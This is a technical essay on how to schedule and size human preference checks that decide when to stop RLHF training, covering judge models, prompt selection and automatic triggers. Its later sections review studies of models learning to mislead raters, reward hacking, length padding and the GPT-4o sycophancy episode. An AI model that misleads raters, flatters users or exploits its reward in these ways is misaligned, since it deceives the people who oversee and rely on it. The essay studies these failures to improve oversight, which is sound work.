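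Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves are idealized and say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records. They considered CUSUM but chose the two-decline rule because it is simpler and easier to interpret. For human votes, CUSUM is worth the extra complexity because it takes the size of each decline into account and lets the team set the false alarm rate on a flat stretch.

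### Spacing the checks

When the chance of a drop varies during a run, the square-root rule still applies to each part of the run. The best number of checks per day is proportional to the square root of λ, so a team should check twice as often when a drop is four times as likely.

The benefit is usually modest. Suppose a team has nine checks and believes there is an 80% chance that any decline will begin in the second half of the run. The rule puts three checks in the first half and six in the second, which shortens the average delay by 10% compared with even spacing. If 80% of declines instead begin in the first half, the delay is 35% longer. If the chance of a decline grows steadily from zero throughout the run, the best spacing shortens the delay by 11% (own calculations, for checks of equal power).

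Concentrating checks helps more when the team has good evidence about when the decline will begin. If there is a 95% chance that it will begin in a particular third of the run, putting about three quarters of the checks there shortens the delay by 44%. But if the decline is actually equally likely to begin at any time, the same schedule roughly doubles the delay (own calculation). The timing of the peak varies enough between runs that I would start from even spacing and shift only a few checks.

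Another option is to space checks by reward instead of training steps. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used this method to study how often models exploited flaws in their reward. The researchers went through the saved checkpoints in order and picked each one whose reward was at least a set amount higher than the last pick's. This gave five to seven intermediate checkpoints per run in one environment and ten or eleven in another.

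Spacing checks by reward concentrates them where the model is changing quickly, but it would be unsafe as the only rule for scheduling stop checks. In the search-agent run in *What Broke & Why*, accuracy fell by about 7 points while the training score stayed level, so a schedule based on rising reward would have included no checks during that time. A team that uses this method should also set a maximum time between checks.

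### A small check first

A team can also begin with a small check and collect more votes only if the result looks bad. Factories do something similar. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (1988), Reynolds, Amin and colleagues proposed taking the next sample soon if the current one suggests a change and waiting longer otherwise.

The book *What Broke & Why* recommends using a small evaluation as a quick check and never as the basis for a decision. It describes evaluations with 36 samples that had a margin of error of 16 points and ranked checkpoints in a different order than a later evaluation with 500 samples.

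For example, a team planning ten checks could collect 300 votes each time. If the current checkpoint wins less than 48% of them, the team collects another 1,290 votes and bases its decision on those alone. An unharmed checkpoint needs the second batch 24% of the time, and the procedure has a 0.51% false alarm rate per check and 80% power against a 5-point drop. An unharmed checkpoint takes about 615 votes on average, compared with 1,160 for a single check with the same error rates (own calculation). Wald's test would need even fewer votes, but it requires a constant stream of them, while this procedure needs at most two orders per check.

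At short-chat prices, the two-stage check saves about $400, but confirming a real drop takes two rounds of voting. If the second round takes a day, the team wastes an extra day of compute whenever there is a real drop. On the 1,000-GPU run from the earlier examples, a day costs $60,000. With a 50% chance of a drop during the run, the extra day costs $30,000 on average, far more than ten checks could save (own calculation).

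Two-stage checks therefore suit small runs and expensive votes. At $343 per expert vote, the same procedure saves about $187,000 per check when training hasn't harmed the model. Experts are too slow to guide a two-week run, but the procedure could save a lot of money when a team compares finished checkpoints.

### Choosing a schedule

A team can work out a schedule in five steps:

1. Decide what drop matters and what chance of a false alarm is acceptable for the whole run.
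2. Estimate the cost of a check, a day of compute and a false alarm, and the chance that a drop begins on any given day.
3. Use the square-root rule to find the best interval for several check sizes, and compare their total costs.
4. Move some checks towards the expected peak, and make sure that no gap is too long to tolerate a collapse.
5. Simulate the schedule on a plateau, a gradual decline and a sudden collapse. If the budget allows only a few hundred votes per check, simulate a pooled test as well.

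In the earlier example of a two-week run on 1,000 GPUs, the team wants to detect a 5-point drop with short-chat votes, which arrive within a day. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a drop will begin during the run, or about 5% per day. A false alarm wastes three days of compute, or $180,000, so the team sets the false alarm rate at 0.5% per check.

| Votes per check | Price of a check | Power | Best interval | Total cost per day |
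|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $790 | 20% | 0.35 days | $9,500 |
| 618 | $1,090 | 46% | 0.64 days | $6,300 |
| 1,160 | $1,600 | 80% | 1.1 days | $4,700 |
| 1,500 | $1,930 | 90% | 1.3 days | $4,500 |
| 2,000 | $2,400 | 97% | 1.4 days | $4,600 |
| 3,000 | $3,360 | over 99% | 1.7 days | $5,000 |

*Own calculation, for checks judged alone. Total cost covers checks, false alarms and training past a drop, but not the wait for results.*

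Checks with 1,500 votes are the cheapest overall, though any size from 1,160 to 2,000 votes is nearly as good. Small checks do badly, even though the rule allows for many more of them, because each has so little power. In this example, the team should buy enough votes to make each check reliable before buying more checks.

An interval of 1.25 days gives 11 checks in two weeks. A smaller run peaked late, so the team expects any decline to begin in the second half. It schedules four checks in the first week, one every 1.75 days, and seven in the second, one per day. The 11 checks use 16,500 votes and cost about $21,000, or 2.5% of the cost of the run.

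If the model stays exactly as good as the reference throughout, the chance of a false alarm is 5.4%. Each check has a 90% chance of catching a 5-point drop. A collapse in the second week would show up in the next check, which would come half a day later on average, and the votes would take another day to arrive.

The expected cost of checks, false alarms and wasted training is about $76,000, including the wait for results. Without any checks during the run, the team would waste $234,000 on average by training past a drop (own calculations). These figures assume independent votes. If each rater casts 40 votes and the correlation among a rater's votes is 0.01, the team would need 1.39 times as many votes, adding about $6,100 to the cost of the checks.

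If a check shows a drop, the team can return to the reference checkpoint immediately, save the later one, and order new votes to confirm the result. If the new votes show no drop, the team resumes from the saved checkpoint and has lost one day of training instead of three. If they confirm the drop, the team has avoided training a declining model for another day.

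## Can judge models and chosen prompts reduce the human votes needed?

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers in minutes, for much less than people charge. Such a judge model can't simply replace human raters, because its preferences differ from theirs. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used a language model judge to compare machine translation systems. The judge scored so many translations that its 95% confidence intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference in human ratings.

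A judge model can still make each human vote more informative. A team can also try to choose more informative prompts, or use an automatic signal to decide when a human check is worth paying for.

### Using human votes to correct a judge

In prediction-powered inference, raters vote on a random sample of pairs, and the judge votes on the same pairs and on many others. The estimate of the current checkpoint's win rate is

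H + λ(J_many − J_same)

H is the win rate in the human votes, J_same is the win rate according to the judge on the same pairs, and J_many is the win rate according to the judge on the other pairs. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count.

Suppose the current checkpoint wins 44% of 300 human votes. A judge model with a bias toward long answers gives it a win rate of 52% on the same pairs and 55% on 20,000 others. The 3-point gap suggests that the 300 pairs were less favourable to the checkpoint than usual, so the human result is probably a little too low. Adding the gap to the human result with a weight of 0.5 raises the estimate from 44% to 45.5%. The judge's bias doesn't affect this correction, because it shifts both of the judge's win rates equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

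The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, but a good weight makes it more precise. When human and judge votes both split about evenly and judge votes are plentiful, the best weight is the correlation ρ between the two verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of human votes needed then falls by a fraction of about ρ². For evenly split votes, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is how often the judge agrees with a human vote.

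| Judge's agreement with human votes | Correlation | Human votes saved | Human votes to detect a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none | 618 |
| 62% | 0.24 | 6% | 583 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% | 538 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 464 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% | 315 |

*Own calculation with the standard test, for unlimited judge votes, an even split and no ties.*

A few thousand judge votes reduce the human votes needed nearly as much as an unlimited number would. At 75% agreement, 1,000 extra judge votes reduce the human votes needed from 618 to 516, and 5,000 reduce them to 477 (own calculation from the formula of Chen and colleagues). On short chats, the 5,000 judge votes would save about $96 in human votes and cost $50 at an assumed one cent each. At $343 per expert vote, saving the same 141 human votes is worth about $48,000, but the team would need 5,000 more professional tasks to run both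 checkpoints on.

If the team drops pairs that raters call a tie but keeps all the judge's other votes, the two sets of pairs are no longer comparable. Suppose 30% of pairs are ties, and the judge prefers the current checkpoint in 45% of the decisive pairs but 55% of the ties. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is then 1.5 points too high. Keeping the ties and scoring them as zero, halfway between a win and a loss, avoids this error. However, if the judge always picks a side, this reduces the saving in human votes at 75% agreement from 25% to about 18% (own calculations).

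A judge also can't reduce noise from raters' personal tastes. If each rater casts 50 votes and the correlation among a rater's votes is 0.01, the saving in human votes at 75% agreement falls from 25% to 17% (own calculation).

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when human and judge verdicts are both yes or no and the pairs are a random sample, no unbiased method can make each human vote worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) votes. Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. At 75% agreement, the limit is 1.33 votes.

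Their best-known result is a stricter limit for cases where the new model may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is no higher than the evaluated model's score, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human votes.

The stricter limit doesn't apply to a stop check, because the model's score is its win rate against a nearly equal checkpoint. That rate is about 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. Only the general limit remains, and under it a judge that agrees with people more than about 85% of the time could cut the number of human votes needed by more than half.

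Disagreement among raters probably limits how many human votes a judge model can save, because no judge can predict the part of a vote that depends on which rater casts it. Near an even split, the share of votes a judge can save (ρ²) can't exceed 2a − 1, where a is how often two raters agree. At 73% agreement, even a perfect judge saves at most 46% of the votes. At 65%, the figure from Stiennon's hardest comparisons, it saves at most 30%, reducing 618 votes to 433 (own calculation). A comparison of neighbouring checkpoints is probably closer to the 65% case.

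High agreement between people and the judge doesn't guarantee any saving when one model is much better. If they each independently prefer that model on 90% of pairs, they agree 82% of the time, but the correlation is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% up. This is less likely with votes between close checkpoints, but a team should still calculate the correlation from its own votes instead of relying on a published agreement rate.

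In most measurements, judge models have only modestly reduced the number of human votes needed. Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4 to judge chatbot answers on MT-Bench could at best nearly double the value of expert votes, and only for some models. In the earlier studies they review, the value of human votes rarely rose by more than 50%, which corresponds to needing a third fewer votes.

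*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of the public's votes in a dataset of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. This implies that about 13% fewer human votes would be needed to compare evenly matched models (own calculation). Newer judges may agree more often, but disagreement among the voters limits how high agreement can go.

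Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the full method by resampling human ratings of translations. They kept between 20 and 200 human ratings per comparison and used automatic scores for 800 more translations. The combined confidence intervals were consistently narrower than those from human ratings alone, and close to 95% of them contained the true difference. A metric trained to predict translation quality helped much more than BLEU, an older measure that counts matching word sequences.

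Their simulations also showed that the usual test could give too many false alarms when there were few human ratings, partly because it estimates the weight and the remaining noise from the same ratings. A permutation test was more reliable but had less power. The excess false alarms should matter less with several hundred votes per check.

A judge model can also give its confidence instead of just a verdict. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities a judge assigned to answers on a multiple-choice test, the gain rose for every model they evaluated. A preference judge could similarly estimate how likely people are to prefer the newer answer, so its judgments would count for less on close pairs.

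### Does the judge keep up with training?

A judge's correlation with people depends on the answers it compares. Stiennon and colleagues tested how well ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, predicted labelers' choices. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on samples from supervised models, which had learned by imitating human-written summaries. On samples from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those samples. By the rule above, ROUGE would have saved 2% of the human votes on the supervised models' samples and none on the others, where the reward model would have saved 6%.

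When the judge's correlation with human votes falls, the team needs more human votes. A change in the judge's bias is more dangerous, because it can reverse the decision if the team reuses an old correction. Suppose that at an early check people split 50–50 and the judge prefers the current checkpoint 52% of the time, so the team subtracts 2 points from the judge's later results. Later the model learns to pad its answers. People now prefer the current checkpoint only 45% of the time, but the judge prefers it 55% of the time. The old correction turns this into 53%, so a 5-point drop looks like a 3-point improvement. Collecting more judge votes would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate without correcting it.

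Overoptimization makes this kind of error more likely, because a judge trained on data similar to the reward model's may overrate the same things. If it does, its bias grows as the answers get worse. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction. They conclude that the bias has to be estimated separately for each model.

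At 75% agreement between the judge and humans, measuring the judge's bias takes as many human votes as measuring the win rate without a judge, because the difference between their verdicts on a pair varies as much as a human vote does. Testing whether the bias has shifted by 5 points since an earlier check takes about 1,240 human votes at each of the two checks, twice as many as an ordinary check needs (own calculations). It is cheaper to collect new human votes at every check and use them to correct the judge. The savings in the table already account for the cost of these votes.

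The team can safely reuse the weight from earlier checks, because a bad weight wastes votes but doesn't bias the result. If the team chose a weight of 0.5 based on an earlier check but the correlation has since fallen to zero, the current check needs 25% more votes than it would without a judge (own calculation). Reusing the weight also avoids estimating it from the votes under test.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine judge votes with human votes on comparisons chosen based on earlier results. They prove that, unless the judge is perfect, some of the human comparisons must still be chosen at random for the conclusions to be valid.

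Newer evidence confirms that judges become less accurate as the models they judge improve, though it doesn't come specifically from reinforcement learning. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model to a hard maths problem. When judges trained on the answers of older, weaker models judged those of newer, stronger ones, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge model and training method. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the older ones.

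If agreement with human votes fell by a similar amount, from 75% to 69%, the saving would shrink from 25% to 14% (own calculation). The fall could be larger in a real training run. The newer models in this experiment weren't trained to raise the judges' scores, whereas training against a reward model pushes a model toward answers that the reward model overrates. In *Rubric Dropout*, the score given by the stronger judge on science questions fell by 21.5 points while the model trained against a cheaper judge. This shows how far two judges can diverge under optimization, but there still seem to be no direct measurements of how well a judge agrees with people during such a run.

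A team can collect this evidence itself by recording how often the judge agrees with its raters at each check. With 464 votes, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 2 points (own calculation), so a fall from 75% to 65% would be clear. The reward model used for training is a poor choice of judge because it may prefer the later checkpoint on nearly every pair. Its verdicts would then hardly vary, so they would help little in predicting which pairs people will judge differently.

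### Choosing prompts

Some prompts reveal a difference between two checkpoints better than others. Raters may split evenly on two jokes but immediately notice when one checkpoint pads what should be a short summary. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether a team can use this to reduce the number of votes it needs.

Lee divides prompts into types and measures the signal in each type by the square of its margin. Before voting starts, the team doesn't know which types contain the signal. If a type gets a smaller share of the votes than its share of the prompts, and most of the signal is in that type, the test will probably miss it. The safest way to divide the votes is therefore in proportion to each type's share of the prompts. Lee proves that no other way of dividing them does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

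If a few prompt types contain most of the signal, a two-stage test can have more power. The team first collects a few votes on every type, then spends the rest of the budget on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins. Lee tested this by replaying existing human votes. On Chatbot Arena, it didn't improve average power and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few of the 15 model pairs.

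The first stage also needs many votes. Lee's guideline is at least 30 votes per prompt type, so 20 types would need at least 600 (own calculation), almost as many as a whole check for a 5-point drop.

A bigger problem for a stop check is that this test is designed to detect a preference in any type of prompt, in either direction. Suppose the newer checkpoint wins 60% of votes on half the types and 40% on the other half. Its overall win rate is 50%, but the margin is large on every type. If the first stage happens to keep three losing types and one winning type of equal size, the win rate in the second stage will be 45%, and the team may stop a run that has done no harm on average.

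Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting for how they choose prompts. A language model uses the prompts and earlier results to predict how people will vote on each prompt, and the method favours prompts that are likely to produce clear evidence. If it picks a prompt twice as often as the prompt's normal share, it halves the factor by which the vote multiplies the gambler's wealth in its betting test. The test therefore still applies to the win rate on the original mix of prompts, even if the predictions are poor.

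This method needed fewer votes than random choice in 57% of trials on LMArena data, 57% on a second dataset and 59% on a third. These percentages show how often the method finished sooner, not how many votes it saved. If both methods were equally good, each would finish first in about half the trials, or slightly fewer if some trials were tied. On LMArena, the standard error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit. On the other two datasets, the results were a little over two standard errors above 50%.

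More obvious ways to pick prompts did worse than random choice. Picking the prompts with the most uncertain outcome beat random choice in only 12% to 38% of trials, and picking those where the two answers differed most in wording beat it in 41% to 44%.

The two studies are compatible. Lee's theorem covers the worst case for a team that knows nothing about where the signal lies, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model's predictions as outside information. The theorem also allows a constant-factor improvement. By Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, if raters agree with each other 73% of the time, a perfect predictor of how they would split on each prompt could save about 31% of the votes needed to detect a small drop (own calculation). Real predictions will save less, and predictions that don't distinguish between prompts will save nothing.

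Savings are much larger in studies that rank many models. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, used only 7% to 22% of the available votes. *UniCBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports saving over 17% of the votes compared with random choice, and over 50% when new models keep joining the ranking. Its method spreads votes evenly over pairs of models and gives new models extra votes. Sargent and colleagues cut costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments, partly by favouring cheaper comparisons. A team with only two checkpoints has just one pair to compare, so it can't save anything by choosing between pairs.

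Prompt selection also risks missing new faults during a long run. A predictor that learns from earlier checks will select more of the kinds of prompts on which earlier checkpoints differed, so a kind where a new fault is developing may get few votes. The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues draws a fixed share of prompts from the normal mix so that every prompt has some chance of being selected. A larger share is somewhat less efficient but protects better against new faults.

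Removing pairs with identical answers is simpler and safer than using a judge model. Neighbouring checkpoints sometimes give the same answer to a factual question, and paying people to call these ties adds no information. At a tie rate of 40%, a team needs about 1,030 verdicts to get 618 decisive votes. If half of those ties come from identical answers, removing them first reduces this to about 820 (own calculation). This saves more verdicts than a judge model would at a realistic agreement rate.

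### Automatic signals that trigger a check

Computers can monitor every training step at almost no cost, so a team could wait to ask people to vote until a warning sign appears, such as a large KL distance, a sudden change in answer length, or unusual activity inside the reward model.

The KL distance at which quality peaks differs between setups, so KL distance is more useful for scheduling checks than for signalling when to stop. The team can space checks at equal steps of the square root of KL distance, for example at distances of 4, 9, 16 and 25. Without a KL penalty, this is roughly the same as checking after equal numbers of training steps. The two schedules differ more when a penalty or a change in the learning rate alters how fast KL distance grows.

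Answer length is easy to measure and could reveal padding early. But longer answers can also be better, and many faults don't affect length. There seem to be no published measurements of how often a trigger based on length or KL divergence detects a decline that human raters would notice.

The most developed detector uses the reward model's internal representation of each answer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps only what matters for human preference. They then measure how far each new answer's numbers are from those of the starting model's answers. They use Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's answers normally vary in each direction.

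If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, each distance can be converted into a p-value. The detector flags answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, and the share of flagged answers indicates how serious the problem is. Miao and colleagues propose using this share to decide when to stop training. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model stood out from the starting model's answers, while the trained models' other answers did not.

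With a threshold of 0.01, the detector should flag about 20 of 2,000 answers from an unchanged model, give or take 4 or 5, so 40 flags would be unlikely to occur by chance (own calculation). The detector could therefore detect a change long before a human check would. However, GPT-4 labelled which answers exploited the reward model, so the tests show that the detector's flags match GPT-4's labels, not that they predict when people will like the answers less.

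The main danger is that a team treats the lack of a trigger as evidence that the model is fine. If a trigger responds to 70% of harmful declines and each human check has 80% power, a team that checks only after a trigger has a 56% chance of catching a harmful decline with its first check (own calculation). The misses are also systematic, because a detector that uses the reward model's internals is most likely to miss faults that the reward model never learned to represent, which are the faults human checks are meant to find.

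Triggers are therefore better for adding checks to a regular schedule than for replacing the scheduled ones. The extra checks need their own share of the false alarm allowance. A team that expects at most five extra checks could reserve one percentage point of a 5% allowance for them, or 0.2 points each. Detecting a 5-point drop in a triggered check would then take about 1,380 votes (own calculation). A pooled betting test doesn't need this reserve, because it stays valid when a trigger sets the timing of a check.

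Replacing regular checks would save little when votes are cheap. On the earlier 1,000-GPU run, cutting half of the 11 scheduled checks would save about $10,600. With a 50% chance of a drop and compute at $60,000 a day, detecting the drop more than about eight hours later on average would cancel that saving (own calculation). Relying on triggers for most checks makes more financial sense when expert votes cost $343 each, but the team should still set a maximum time between human checks.

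## What damage would more votes fail to reveal?

More votes make up for random mistakes by raters, as the earlier formulas for disagreement show, but they can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Suppose careful experts would find the current checkpoint 5 points worse than the reference, but it wins 52% of raters' votes because it has learned a style they like. A standard test then signals a drop about 2% of the time with 100 votes, and only 0.4% of the time with 618 (own calculation). The larger test is more likely to miss the drop in quality because it measures the raters' mistaken preference more precisely.

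### Answers that mislead raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can raise human approval without making answers more correct. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

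For each task, the raters judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

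| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

*Figures from Wen and colleagues, before and after training. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong.*

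Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a change of −1.8 points for the first row. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters judged one answer at a time, so the study didn't measure preference votes directly. If raters approved half of the older model's programs, and voted for the program they approved of whenever they approved of only one, a 14.3-point rise in approval would give the newer model about 64% of decisive votes (own calculation, treating the two approvals as independent). With that result, a preference check would have given no reason to stop training.

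A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions how often normal training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it. The reviewers reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

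*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* doesn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and it doesn't dispute that optimizing for human feedback can reward misleading people. In a reply printed there, the original researchers say that the kind of truncation that hid the passage from the reward model is common in popular training software. They also say that hiding the passage imitated real raters, who don't have time to check long texts.

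The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. It does less to weaken the finding that people often fail to notice when a model has become misleading, which matters most for a stop check. The raters approved more wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides newer evidence of the same pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including unverified claims and technically true statements meant to mislead.

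There is little evidence that giving raters slightly more time or slightly better tools helps. The students in Wen and colleagues' study spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Removing the time limit may help more, because the reading benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

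A team can also have experts fact-check a random sample of pairs and use ordinary votes to make the expert result more precise, just as human votes can correct a judge model. This removes the raters' shared bias, but if the votes match the experts' verdicts 75% of the time, it reduces the number of fact-checked verdicts needed by only a quarter.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, four days after the rollout started. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a finished model rather than when to stop training, but it faced much the same problem of interpreting human approval.

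According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test before the launch measured it.

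A larger A/B test would probably have confirmed that users liked the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People who rate an answer right after reading it don't yet know whether its advice was good. The update had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training and testing therefore both relied partly on users' immediate reactions.

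OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model before release. The case supports listening to expert testers, but it is only one case. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

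*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference for agreement can grow during training. If answers that agree with a user's false belief get higher rewards on average than answers that correct it, even weak optimization makes agreement more common. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores g points higher than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg), where β is the strength of optimization (the inverse of the KL coefficient).

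Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a g of 0.5, and the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. Agreement then rises to 29% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 4. If 10% of prompts contain a false belief and votes split evenly on the rest, the model at β = 4 would win about 50.5% of votes against the starting model. A preference check would therefore show a slight improvement even though sycophancy had more than tripled. A test that counts how often each model endorses a false belief would need only about 15 false-belief prompts per model to detect the change (own calculations).

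That test is cheap because the team already knows what to look for, but it would not detect a fault that nobody had thought of.

### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered labelers' preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about 5 points, to about 65% for the largest model. An effect of that size could hide all of the 5-point drop that a 618-vote check is designed to detect.

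*Skewed Score* (2025) adds the difference in length to the statistical model of the votes. In its simplest form, the log-odds that the current checkpoint wins are

a + b × (length of its answer − length of the other answer)

Here b measures how much raters favour length, and a is their preference between answers of equal length. If one checkpoint usually writes longer answers, estimating a takes more votes than estimating the plain win rate. The team needs 25% more votes if the average difference in length is half its standard deviation. If the average difference equals its standard deviation, the team needs twice as many votes, or about 1,240 for a 5-point drop (own calculation).

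A simpler check is to look only at pairs where the winning text wasn't longer. In *SAGA* (2026), a study of Nordic language models, native speakers preferred the trained model's Icelandic text in 78% of decisive judgments, and in 77% when its text was no longer than the other model's. That subset had only 43 decisive judgments, so its standard error is at least 6 points (own calculation). Replacing people with judge models wouldn't remove the bias toward longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), such judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs.

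Correcting for length can also remove a real preference. Yang and colleagues took pairs of legal documents and regenerated the weaker one to reverse which was longer, then had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. Length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better documents. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. But careful legal work tends to be longer because it covers more exceptions, so some of the lawyers' preference for length may have been justified. A team should therefore look at the win rate both with and without the correction. If only the corrected rate has fallen, the team can ask experts whether the extra text is useful.

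### Rare failures

Suppose the current checkpoint is as good as the reference on 99% of prompts but always loses on the other 1%. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, and detecting that drop takes about 62,000 votes. At the earlier price of $0.68 per decisive vote on short chats, which allows for ties and discarded verdicts, those votes would cost about $42,000. A loss also counts the same whether the answer was dangerous or just clumsy, so the win rate doesn't show how much harm the failure does.

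Looking for the failure itself is much cheaper. A random sample of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Judging 300 single answers would cost about $120, or 40 cents each, if each takes as long as a short-chat comparison (own calculation, with no ties or discarded judgments to pay for). In general, the number of prompts for a 95% chance is about

3 / (share of prompts affected × chance that a rater recognizes the failure)

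If raters recognize the failure only half the time, the team needs about 600 prompts. If the failure affects one prompt in a thousand and raters always recognize it, the team needs about 3,000. Raters will also flag some good answers by mistake. With a 1% rate of false flags, 300 prompts produce about three false flags and three real ones, and an expert can quickly review all six. The expert should also see the reference checkpoint's answers to the same prompts, to check whether the failure is new.

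Knowing which kind of question triggers the failure helps even more. If the failure affects one in five questions about drug doses, a sample of 14 such questions has a 95% chance of including at least one failure (own calculation). But a failure that no rater recognizes will go unnoticed in a sample of any size.

Failure rates can differ widely between medical specialties. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness, and found a clinically significant failure on at least one of these in 89.9% of answers about heart recordings, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. An overall win rate would not show this difference, or a decline confined to one specialty, so a team with a medical product should report failure rates by specialty.

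When a model is widely used, even rare failures affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If each person sent only one prompt a week, a failure on 1% of prompts would affect 5 million answers.

### Prompts and raters that differ from real use

A check measures the win rate on its own mix of prompts, which may differ from real use. Suppose the current checkpoint wins 52% of votes on short questions and 40% on long conversations. If long conversations make up 10% of the test, the measured win rate is 50.8%. If they make up 40% of real use, the win rate in real use is 47.2%. The check would then show a small gain even though the win rate in real use is almost 3 points below 50%.

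Giving more weight to votes on long conversations corrects the result, but in this example it takes twice as many votes to reach the same precision (own calculations). Drawing the test prompts from real use avoids the need for these extra votes. Results can differ greatly between easy and hard prompts. Elhassan and colleagues found accuracy failures in 23.7% of ratings on shorter medical cases and 38.7% on longer ones.

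The choice of raters matters in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which models learned to write summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor. They responded by training and monitoring labelers as described earlier. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This training works if the researchers' standard is the right one, but it also makes the labelers less like ordinary users.

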